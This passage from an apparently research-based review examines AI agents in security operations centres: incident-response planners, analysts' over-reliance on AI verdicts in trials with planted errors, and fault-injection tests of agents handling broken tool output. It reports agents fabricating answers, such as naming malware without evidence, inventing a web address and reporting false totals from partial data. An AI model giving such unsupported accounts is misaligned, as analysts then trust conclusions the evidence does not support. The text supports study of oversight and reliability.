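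The feedback correctly identified good and bad actions. A SOC would get help of that quality only from an expert or an accurate twin.

### What the planner inherited

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, had already built most of these parts. They trained a small model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. During an incident, software looked up outside threat intelligence on names and vulnerabilities in the logs. The model then proposed three candidate actions, simulated the rest of the recovery three times for each, and picked the action with the shortest average recovery.

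The 2025 planner always picked one of its three candidate actions, even if all of them were bad. It needed 13.46 actions on the same four datasets, so abstention and feedback saved about 1.4 actions. Lookahead and training, which the 2025 planner already had, contributed far more. Removing the lookahead from that planner raised its count to 20.87, and removing the training raised it to 25.68.

The 2025 paper proves that the lookahead filters out hallucinated actions if at least one candidate is good and:

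$$\delta > 2\,\eta\,\lVert J\rVert\,(\lVert\tilde{J}\rVert+1)$$

Here δ is the smallest expected saving from a useful action, and η measures the model's error in predicting what an action will do, from 0 (perfect) to 2. The last two terms are the longest expected recovery in reality and in the model's predictions. The theorem also assumes enough simulations to estimate the averages well. If both recoveries take 13 actions and a useful action saves at least one, η must be below 1/364, or about 0.003, which few models are likely to achieve on a live network.

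If the condition holds, the remaining danger is that every candidate is hallucinated. With a hallucination rate of $h$ and $N$ independent candidates, the chance of that is $h^N$. Hammar and colleagues estimated $h$ from $L$ sampled actions and showed that the true rate exceeds the estimate by ε or more with a probability of at most:

$$e^{-2\varepsilon^2L}$$

They used 30 samples and 99% confidence, which allows the true rate to be almost 28 percentage points above the estimate. In the experiment, hallucinations fell roughly linearly as they added candidates, much more slowly than $h^N$. They took this as a sign that the condition did not fully hold, and advise that a person validate most actions before execution.

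### Revising the attack model

Both planners compare the model's predictions with one another. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, a paper by Gao, Hammar and Li for a 2026 symposium of the AI association AAAI, instead compares its predictions with the security alerts that arrive after it acts. It starts with a guess about the attacker's tactics and, for each possible response, predicts the next state of the recovery and the next alerts. If the real alerts differ significantly from the predicted ones, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests a more likely tactic and the agent plans again.

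This agent needed 10.3 actions, or 12.62 without the revisions. Gao and colleagues compare this with 13.46 for the 2025 planner. They probably reused that figure and those for the three general-purpose models from the 2025 paper, since the figures match to the second decimal, even though they scored their own agent with a different grader, GPT-5.2, which also suggested the revisions.

Checking predictions against the logs is an improvement, because it can reject a wrong theory of the attack even when every prediction agrees. But it can also reject a correct theory when logs are missing. Before planning several steps ahead, the agent checks that more than 60% of the alert types it predicts for a tactic appear in the logs. If it correctly predicts five types but the SOC has lost the records of two, exactly 60% match, so the correct tactic fails the check.

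The instructions for the revision make the problem worse because GPT-5.2 must choose from a list of tactics that doesn't include the possibility that the sensor is off. If an attacker switches off the sensor that would have recorded their outside connections, the agent may conclude that they made none. The list should include missing data as an explanation, and the agent should check the sensor before it changes its theory.

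The alert predictions are also much less accurate during normal activity, so a mismatch at those times is weak evidence for any conclusion. They had an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common attack types. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false alerts.

### When the predictions agree and are wrong

Suppose an attacker steals a hospital employee's password, signs in to a file server and then creates a second account on the backup server. The backup server's logs are missing. The planner proposes disabling the stolen account, resetting its password or isolating the file server, and predicts six more actions after each. The score is 1, the maximum, so the planner acts. None of the three proposed actions affects the second account, so the hospital may later restore its files from a server that the attacker still controls.

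*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a language model repeats each time it is asked the same question. These errors were no rarer in larger models, and all four types of detection method that the researchers tested performed poorly on them. Evidence from a second model helped, because different models often make different errors. In the hospital, though, a second model would receive the same incomplete logs, so a second source of data, such as the backup server's current list of accounts, would be more useful.

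Shared gaps also undermine the $h^N$ formula. Suppose a missing log makes every candidate wrong in 10% of incidents, and every candidate is right in the rest. The overall error rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 0.1% chance that three candidates are all wrong, when the true chance is 10%.

The 2026 threshold could protect against this if the calibration cases included incidents with missing logs. But if five of the 100 hallucinated cases had scored a perfect 1, the 96th-lowest score would also be 1. The planner acts only above its threshold, so it would never act, which would be safe but useless. A SOC could instead keep one threshold for incidents with complete logs and make the planner abstain whenever a completeness label shows a gap in a source that the plan depends on.

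An outdated twin is harder to notice because its feedback looks like independent confirmation. If the hospital connected its pharmacy through a network switch last week and the twin is a month old, shutting down the switch causes no trouble in the twin. The planner adds this result to its prompt and becomes more likely to recommend the shutdown. More rounds of feedback would only help it find the best action for last month's network. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a collection of papers on automated defence, says it is unrealistic to assume a perfect model of the infrastructure.

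### Whether the experiments cover missing data

None of these experiments removed logs to test whether the planner would detect that they were missing. The closest test ran the 2025 planner without threat intelligence, which raised the average number of actions from 13.46 to 14.68 and the rate of failed recoveries from 3.0% to 4.1%. But that information came from outside sources, and the planner still had all the logs of the attack.

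Two later studies used a working digital twin. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, simulated attacks on five servers. Their agent recovered the network in about 90% of trials, compared with 50% to 65% for two earlier methods, one of them the 2025 planner. The agent uses the model to generate ten assessments of the attack and keeps the tactics that appear in more than half. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent plans less well if the resulting assessment is wrong.

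Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, check the model's assessment by replaying the suspected attack in a digital twin with 33 components. If the replay affects different computers or raises different alerts from the real incident, the model gets one chance to revise. In one scenario, revising raised the detection rate for one attack step from 15% to 65%. But in the "novice" scenario, the model still missed 40% of the attack steps on average after revising. If every recovery plan fails in the twin, the system takes no action, which is the right default.

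Both studies measured success inside the twin. A plan that works in the twin but would fail on the real network counts as a success, so these results can't show what happens when the twin is out of date. Building the twin from fresh snapshots during the incident, as the five-server study suggests for cloud systems, would reduce the risk of relying on an outdated twin, but it would not recover logs that no longer exist.

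### Collecting evidence before acting

The cost rule can also show whether another check is worthwhile. In the example with an even chance that the sensor was off, the risk is 6.4% and the AI should escalate, at a cost of 5. If it first checks the sensor, there is a 48% chance of learning that it was working. The risk then falls to 2.6% and the AI can dismiss the case. Otherwise the risk rises to 10% and it escalates:

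$$0.48 \times 2.6 + 0.52 \times 5 \approx 3.8$$

The check is worth making if it costs less than about 1.2 units, and looking up a sensor's status should cost far less than that. Testing a full plan in a digital twin may cost more. In the 33-component study, planning took between 80 and 107 minutes on average, and ransomware can do most of its damage in that time.

### Steps that can be undone

When the AI can't wait for better evidence, it should prefer actions it can reverse. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that may take only reversible actions on its own, such as isolating an email or ending a login session. A person must authorise permanent ones, such as wiping data. The agent also attaches a reversal script to the analyst's ticket for every action it proposes.

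Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for reversing an action so that the earlier state is restored exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email to customers fails the last condition even if the agent deletes its own copy.

Their experiments also show that an undo can do new damage. Restoring the agent's saved copy of a file erased any edits someone else had made after the agent's. Merging the changes worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the software left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Likewise, if an AI adds a firewall rule to block an address and an analyst then adds ten more rules, restoring the old rule file would remove all eleven. The AI should delete only its own rule, after checking that nobody has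 changed it.

People also disagree about what counts as reversible. One of the paper's authors, acting as a reviewer with help from an AI, rated 148 software tools on a five-level scale. The ratings matched the draft classification for only 75 tools, and most of the other ratings were stricter. A SOC should agree on how to classify actions before an incident and, like Waghmare and Sufi's software, treat unfamiliar ones as irreversible.

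### Scoring damage and reversibility together

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reversibility with the damage an action might do. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs operational faults such as memory leaks, not attacks. It tries each repair in a twin and estimates the blast radius $B$, the harm to services that depend on the target. The reversibility $r$ runs from 0 to 1. Undoing a configuration change scores 0.90 and restarting a service scores 0.10. The confidence that the system could safely reverse the repair is:

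$$RC = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1-r)$$

$B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the current candidates. GuardedAct carries out a repair if $RC$ is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers the decision to a person. In 500 trials, it damaged 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when a language model acted directly. It also fixed more faults (87% against 64%), but it referred 35% of actions to people.

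The formula has a flaw that matters for security. If the only candidate is a restart with a blast radius of 2, $RC$ is 0.10 and a person decides. If the model also suggests a more damaging action with a blast radius of 5, the restart's $RC$ rises to 0.64 and GuardedAct carries out the restart, even though it is no safer than before. Dividing by a fixed limit on acceptable damage would fix this.

Cai and colleagues also point out that GuardedAct may carry out a safe-looking action on the wrong target, and that it assumes a complete map of which services depend on which. A missing link makes an action look safer than it is. If the map doesn't show that the pharmacy relies on a server, GuardedAct estimates that restarting that server would cause the pharmacy no harm.

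### Actions that expire

A short isolation can protect the network while an analyst looks at the case. Suppose that half an hour of waiting lets a real attack do 10 units of harm, as before, and that isolating a healthy office computer for that half hour costs 2. Isolating it during the review is cheaper than leaving it connected when:

$$2(1-p) < 10p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 17\%$$

At 10%, the computer should stay connected while the analyst reviews the case. The first section estimated 53% for a sensor that an attacker may have switched off, and at that level the AI should isolate the computer. If the harm from half an hour offline is 60 because the computer runs a patient monitor, the threshold for isolating it rises to 86%.

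With this option available, the AI also needs stronger evidence before isolating an office computer indefinitely. The threshold goes back up from 70% to about 87%, because a short isolation during the review already prevents most of the harm from waiting.

The expiry time should be part of the original command, so that the isolation still ends if the AI crashes or loses its connection. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly allows a deferred action to time out into a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. But reconnecting automatically is risky, because an attacker could wait half an hour. For an office computer, it would be safer for the AI to extend the isolation once and call a second analyst. The costs still add up if nobody answers. After ten hours, a needless isolation at 2 units per half hour has cost 40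 units, as much as the mistake the AI was trying to avoid.

### Approval for the rest

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. It also recommends judging an undo by its consequences. Reconnecting a pharmacy computer takes seconds, but it doesn't give patients the medicine they missed. For a hospital with incomplete logs, the limits could look like this:

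| Action | What an undo leaves behind | Limit when evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Save logs that are about to expire | Nothing to undo | No approval needed |
| End a login session | The user may lose unsaved work | No approval needed, but tell the user |
| Isolate an office computer | Lost working time | Half an hour, while an analyst reviews the case |
| Isolate a pharmacy computer | Delayed medicines | Approval first |
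| Wipe a computer | Lost evidence and any files without a backup | Approval first, and only after copying the disk |

A request for approval should name the missing evidence and describe what happens if the analyst does nothing. For the pharmacy computer, it could read: "We have no network records after 08:50. If you don't isolate the computer, it stays connected and any attack can continue. If you do, the pharmacists will need to dispense by hand."

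## Whether human analysts catch a wrong verdict

When an AI escalates a case or asks for approval, a person has to notice any mistakes it has made, and SOC staff doubt that people always will. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern among the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*.

The findings of two recent studies seem to conflict. In a Microsoft trial, nearly half of the analysts missed an attack that an AI had wrongly labelled harmless. In a university SOC, analysts often overruled their AI, including once when it reported malware without evidence.

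### Automation bias and the opposite error

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. An analyst with this bias may isolate a healthy computer because the AI flagged it as infected, or overlook an attack because the AI raised no alarm. In one experiment described in the report, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

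The opposite error is to ignore a sound warning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance.

To measure either error, researchers need to know the right answer and, ideally, what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had both for medical experts who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but that is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher.

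### A trial with planted errors

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that judges emails reported by employees as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial randomly divided 167 security analysts from outside the company into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
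- 59 saw the emails that the AI considered malicious first, but did not know that an AI had chosen the order.
- 56 saw the same order, along with the AI's verdicts, its reasons and its usual accuracy.

Everyone could open the same evidence for each email, including screenshots, links and attachments. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

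The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create errors. For a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached the agent's reason for clearing a similar harmless one. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, was given the reason from a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Bono made sure nothing in the reason obviously conflicted with the email.

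Each queue held five malicious emails, one with a planted "not malicious" verdict. It also held one harmless email that the AI appeared to call malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct, which was true of their queue (19 of 20).

The planted reasons resemble what a triage agent might write when data are missing. In a published example, an agent cleared an email because it found no evidence of phishing, even though it had no data on the reputation of the sender's domain.

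### What the analysts missed

Bono published these error rates for analysts who worked without AI and analysts who saw the AI's verdicts. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Analyst's error | No AI | With verdicts and reasons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an attack that the AI had caught | 18% | 12% | 0.37 |
| Missed the attack with a planted "not malicious" verdict | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |
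| Called a harmless email malicious when the AI had cleared it | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Called a harmless email malicious when the AI had a planted "malicious" verdict | 48% | 54% | 0.57 |

A "not malicious" verdict made analysts much more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. It prevented many false alarms, but it also raised the share of analysts who missed the planted attack by 29 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval, 12 to 46). Each analyst saw one planted attack email, so this is an increase from about 9 of 52 analysts to about 26 of 56.

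Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe". The figure most likely comes from Bono's trial, where the ratio is 2.7, with a rough interval from 1.4 to 5.2. But it applies only to attacks that the AI wrongly cleared. Across all five attacks in a queue, the analysts with AI verdicts missed about the same share as those without:

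$$\frac{4 \times 12\% + 46\%}{5} \approx 19\%, \qquad \frac{4 \times 18\% + 17\%}{5} \approx 18\%$$

That balance depends on how often the AI is right. If missing data caused it to clear half of the attacks and the same rates held, analysts would miss 29% of the attacks. Analysts might start to distrust such an AI, but only if they found out about its mistakes.

The analysts also made the opposite error, rejecting 12% of the AI's correct "malicious" verdicts even though Bono had told them that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right.

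Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve "malicious" verdicts. They spent 2.8 minutes on malicious emails with AI, compared with 1.9 minutes without it. But the evidence from the planted "malicious" verdicts is weak, because the interval for their effect runs from about 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more.

The order of the emails may also have contributed to the missed attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts always reached the planted attack after the five emails that the AI had flagged, when they may have been tired or expecting only harmless emails. Error rates for the group that saw only the AI's ordering could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono did not publish them.

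### Closing "benign" emails unseen

In normal use, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono estimated the effect by combining the analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the AI's decisions on the others. The published rates and times give these estimates for a 25-email queue:

| Who reviews the emails | Attacks missed | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
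| Analyst without AI reviews all 25 | 18% | 57 minutes |
| Analyst with AI verdicts reviews all 25 | 19% | 51 minutes |
| Analyst with AI verdicts reviews the 5 flagged emails | 30% | about 14 minutes |

The paper labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes. The six minutes saved by analysts who reviewed everything could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Most of the speed gain comes from not reading the other 20 emails. Bono estimates that analysts would find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute this way, with 83% of that gain coming from closing emails unseen and 17% from the AI's verdicts and reasons. The estimate rises to 6.5 times if the AI makes no mistakes and 12% of the emails are malicious, as in the original collection.

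When analysts reviewed emails the AI had cleared, 54% of them caught the planted attack, which would have been missed if the email had been closed unread. Bono argues that this review adds little because people usually agree with the AI. Reading the 20 cleared emails takes about 36 minutes, so catching each extra attack takes a little over an hour of work. It would take about two hours if only 12% of emails were malicious and the AI were equally accurate. That could be worthwhile for a bank but not for a small company.

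Bono also reports no statistically significant loss of recall, the share of attacks found. Overall recall was 79% without AI and 70% with unseen closure, and the gap narrowed to 4 points after an adjustment for experience. One stated aim of the trial was to check whether recall stayed within about 3 points of manual work, but a trial this small could easily miss a real loss.

### An AI companion in a working SOC

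*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that investigates alerts at a large university. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's security operations center for about 14 months and built the AI around the team's existing routine. The AI searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, finds out who owns a device and drafts a report. It cannot change any system, and an analyst makes the final decision.

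Other analysts used the AI during the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts) from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six experienced analysts chose which tickets to give the AI, and three of them handled 100 of the 108.

Analysts reused much of the AI's writing. The median similarity between the AI's draft and the analyst's final report was 96.7%, and 35 reports kept the draft's text almost word for word. But the score ignores word order, and even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50% because they mentioned the same addresses and computers. A high score also doesn't show whether the analyst checked the draft or just pasted it.

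Analysts agreed with the AI's verdict on 72 tickets (67%). The published counts break down as follows:

| AI's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts clearly did not accept everything. They also removed the AI's recommended action from 34 reports and filed them with no action.

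But the analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts, and nobody independently checked those cases. If two of them had been real attacks, the table would look the same. The study therefore can't show whether these analysts would catch the kind of error Bono planted.

### The malware that nobody found

In all seven outright disagreements, the AI's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues consider six of these to be judgment calls. In four, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

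The seventh was a clear AI error. A Windows computer had contacted a public website that shows visitors their internet address. The site is legitimate, but some malware that steals passwords uses such sites to report a victim's address, so a detection rule raised an alert. The alert linked, as background, to a page about one such malware sample on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, but nothing connected the sample to this computer.

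The AI wrote in its draft that it had found no matching process events (records of a related program running). But it still named the malware as though it were on the computer, and wrote that the traffic matched the malware's behaviour. The analyst closed the case as benign.

The draft mentioned the empty search, which was evidence against its own conclusion, so the analyst had a good chance of spotting the mistake. If the AI had left the search out, the analyst would have seen only a named piece of malware and apparently matching traffic. The analyst was probably right to close the case, but the lack of process events supports that decision only if the computer's sensor was working.

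Another error was harder to see. The AI listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address had the same format as the ones the alert warned about, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it came from.

Analysts also supplied missing data by hand on 12 tickets where the AI's tools failed to identify the device, its user or the content of the traffic. One analyst noticed from a screenshot that a search had returned nothing because the AI had looked in only one type of log.

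Such screenshots led the analysts to use the AI more. At first it described its search results in text, and analysts gave it only three tickets in more than four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had the software attach a picture of each result page. In the last four weeks, analysts used the AI on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Separate software captures the pictures, so the language model can't make them up, but a genuine picture of an empty result doesn't show whether the log was complete.

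### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Analysts in both usually accepted a "benign" verdict, and neither study clearly showed them setting aside their own judgment for a "malicious" one. The main difference is that only Bono knew which "benign" verdicts were wrong.

Bono's planted errors may also have been unusually convincing, because each came with a reason written for a similar harmless email. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. A natural error may come with a visible contradiction, as the malware report did. But those without one are the hardest to notice, so they are the most likely to be missing from Banstola and colleagues' count.

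The analysts' knowledge differed too. Outsiders in the Microsoft trial could not know which newsletters or suppliers were normal for the company. The university's analysts knew that students often use Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet. After the AI called 15 tunnel alerts uncertain, the analysts closed them as benign. This was usually sensible, but attackers use the same tunnels, and an attacker using one would look much like a student.

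In-house analysts may also lose some of this advantage as they come to depend on the AI. One of the university's analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had used AI for three months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

Finally, checking took less effort at the university. Analysts there saw screenshots of the evidence in the draft and had to sign the final report. In the trial, analysts saw the verdict on the main screen but had to open a separate folder for the evidence, and they earned more for finishing quickly. This difference is consistent with the larger experiment, in which people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more effort. Neither the university study nor the trial isolated the effect of effort, so it is unclear how much showing the evidence on the main screen would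 have reduced the 46%.

### Verdicts that list missing data

Neither study tested whether analysts make fewer mistakes when a verdict lists the missing data. Emails are also unusually easy to check, because most of the evidence is in the email itself. According to Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, a preview version of the same agent now handles some identity and cloud alerts. For a suspicious sign-in, the evidence may be in a log that never arrived, so even a careful analyst may find nothing that contradicts a wrong "benign" verdict.

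Research on other kinds of display suggests that they can help people reject wrong AI advice. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed wrong advice less often when they could see the AI's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. But neither a confidence score nor a list of sources shows an analyst which log is missing. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

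In the university's records, analysts deleted the AI's stated uncertainty on 26 tickets and closed the cases as benign. They often had good reasons, but later readers of the report would not know that the AI had been unsure. A list of missing data could be lost in the same way, so the case software should keep it even if the analyst changes the verdict.

The wording of an escalation also matters. In the previous section's cost example, dismissing a case with a 6.4% risk costs 6.4 units on average, while escalating it costs 5 if the analyst never misses an attack. Suppose instead that analysts miss 17% of attacks when they see no verdict and 46% when the AI adds "probably benign", as in Bono's trial. The costs of escalating become:

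$$5 + 6.4 \times 0.17 \approx 6.1, \qquad 5 + 6.4 \times 0.46 \approx 7.9$$

Escalating a case is still worthwhile without the label, but with it, the SOC would do better to dismiss the case. An AI that lacks the evidence for a verdict should therefore not add a reassuring guess when it escalates. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also describes cognitive forcing, in which people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. This could help with high-risk cases, though the AI would then save analysts less time.

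A direct test could use alerts with known correct verdicts and remove an important log. One group of analysts would see a confident "benign" verdict, and another would see "inconclusive" with the missing log named. If each analyst judged one attack, the test would need about 87 analysts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed attacks from 46% to 26%. The test should also include harmless alerts with the same log missing, because analysts could avoid missing attacks by escalating every alert.

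A SOC can test whether its analysts depend too much on AI by running what Bengio and colleagues call reliance drills. It could plant wrong "benign" verdicts among the cases analysts review and count how many they catch. Early results would be imprecise. If analysts caught 11 of 20 planted verdicts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

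## Testing an agent by breaking its tools and data

A SOC can test an AI agent with fault injection, which means deliberately breaking the agent's inputs or tools, for example by planting bad data, and recording how it behaves. Because the testers chose the fault, they know which evidence the agent lacked and what it should have done. A SOC can test its analysts in a similar way by planting wrong verdicts to see whether they catch them.

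Most published fault-injection studies of AI agents use tasks outside security, such as booking flights, looking up account balances or adding up sales figures. The results help explain how language models treat bad tool output, but the error rates could be quite different in a SOC.

### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault produces an error message or a timeout. In a silent fault, the tool returns a success code and a normal-looking result that is empty, partial, old or wrong.

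Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared the two. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, for facts from fictional company systems, such as a server's processor use. The model could get each fact only through a tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. The researchers counted an answer as false if it gave a value that the tool's output didn't support, or refused for an invented reason. Each row covers 86 questions, and the SOC examples are illustrations:

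| What the tool returned | Possible equivalent in a SOC | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | The log store rejects a search | 0% |
| Timeout | The search takes too long | 0% |
| Success, but cut off before the value | A sign-in list ends before the time of the attack | 3.5% |
| Success, but no data | A search finds zero rows | 8.1% |
| Success, but the field is missing | A connection record has no destination | 14.0% |
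| Success, but expired | The inventory lists a server's previous owner | 18.6% |
| Success, but garbled | An address contains random characters | 23.3% |
| Success, but redacted | "[REDACTED]" replaces a username | 45.3% |

The last two figures may overstate the danger. Repeating "[REDACTED]" as the answer counted as false, but an analyst would notice it at once. The name of a server's previous owner would be harder to catch, because it looks just like a current owner's name.

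Cut-off results did little harm in this test because the one value the model needed was visibly absent. They are much more dangerous when an agent has to calculate something from many records. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents gave a false answer in 38% of runs. When the computer denied them permission, they gave a false answer in 15% and admitted failure in 78%.

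In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the right figure was 48,750. An agent counting failed sign-ins in a partial log could make the same mistake. The 38% figure is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the output contained nothing for it to remove.

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts bad data the first time it receives them and bases its answer on them. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes the same danger as "silent amplification", in which a small gap in a tool's output leads to a larger error because the agent treats the output as complete evidence.

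### Recovering from loud faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, dated 2025 but released in January 2026) ran 1,280 tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Its headline result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the instructions, not from faults. When faults affected about 18% of tool calls, success fell by 7.5% for a simple agent and by 10% for one that reflects on its mistakes before trying again.

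Gupta also tested some faults separately and concluded that rate limits, where a service refuses requests after receiving too many, did the most damage. But each fault had only 80 runs. The agents succeeded in 75 with rate limits, 78 with partial responses and 79 with timeouts, so the conclusion rests on a difference of three or four runs. Gupta included stale data in the general mixture of faults but gave no separate result for them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), another test of tool use, leaves stale data and plausible but wrong output for future versions. This is a serious omission for a SOC, where old inventories and runbooks are so common.

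Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested seven classes of fault: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed output, changed data formats, partial responses, stale information and contradictory evidence. Their orchestrator, the software that manages an agent's tool calls, identifies the class of fault and picks a matching repair. For example, it retries after a timeout but runs a fresh search when information is stale. Across 1,800 runs on 100 tasks, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried.

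These runs were simulations with fixed rules and no live language model. In a small test with a live model, every method, including simple retrying, succeeded in all 30 of its runs, so there is little evidence yet that the orchestrator helps real agents. In the main test, the orchestrator also received a signal that something was wrong when data were stale. A SOC rarely gets such a signal from an old inventory.

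### Wrong data that look right

Babu and Agrawal tested silent faults separately by replacing correct tool output with a plausible wrong value. Systems without a verifier, a component that checks the result before the system returns it, gave a wrong answer without detecting the error in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. The orchestrator without a verifier had the highest rate of all, because it starts repairs only after something detects a fault. With a verifier, it gave no undetected wrong answers.

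The perfect score would be hard to reproduce in a SOC. The researchers designed each wrong value to break the task's success criterion, which they knew in advance. In a real investigation, nobody has the correct answer to check against. The verifier also made little difference in the test with a live model, raising the number of successful runs from 29 to 30 out of 30.

Kaynar and colleagues put their monitor through a harder test and got a more modest result. The monitor combines a second, stronger language model with ordinary code, which checks whether the figures in an answer appear in the tool output and recalculates totals. It cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. This kind of check can catch an invented number, but not a total that the agent correctly added up from half the rows. Catching an incomplete total requires outside evidence, such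 as the expected number of records.

Instructions can also reduce false answers. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had worked, false answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on well-formed results that contained a wrong number. Agents warned about a result still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% between models. This option had no effect when the agents had no evidence of a fault. Models need outside help to doubt a plausible number, though they can recognize a garbled value on their own. SOCs therefore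 have good reason to combine completeness labels with an "inconclusive" verdict, since either one alone may achieve little.

### Whether a larger model copes better

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. To inject a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) analysed 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. In their mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were silent errors in the content, and 10% were delays or calls that never returned. About 91% were permanent, lasting until someone fixed them. The rest either cleared up on their own (transient) or came and went (intermittent).

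People can report only the faults they notice, so the true share of silent faults could be well above 19%. The researchers acknowledge that public reports over-represent persistent faults that are easy to reproduce, and they treat the mix of faults as a stress test.

The experiment covered 25 tasks, using two sizes of the same open model, gpt-oss, in three agent frameworks, totaling 1,350 runs. A control condition passed every call through the fault-injection software unchanged, to check that the software itself did not hurt performance. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%.

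The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model. It also finished fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though that gap could be due to chance. The paper's subtitle, *Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, is too broad for a comparison of two models from one family, and the results don't rule out a modest benefit from size.

In another family, Kaynar and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B gave false answers in 19% of faulted runs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 26%, though the larger model may just be better at the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered about equally often (63% and 68%), but Haiku gave false answers in 19% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. A SOC that compared these two models only on how often they recovered would miss the difference in false answers, which is more important.

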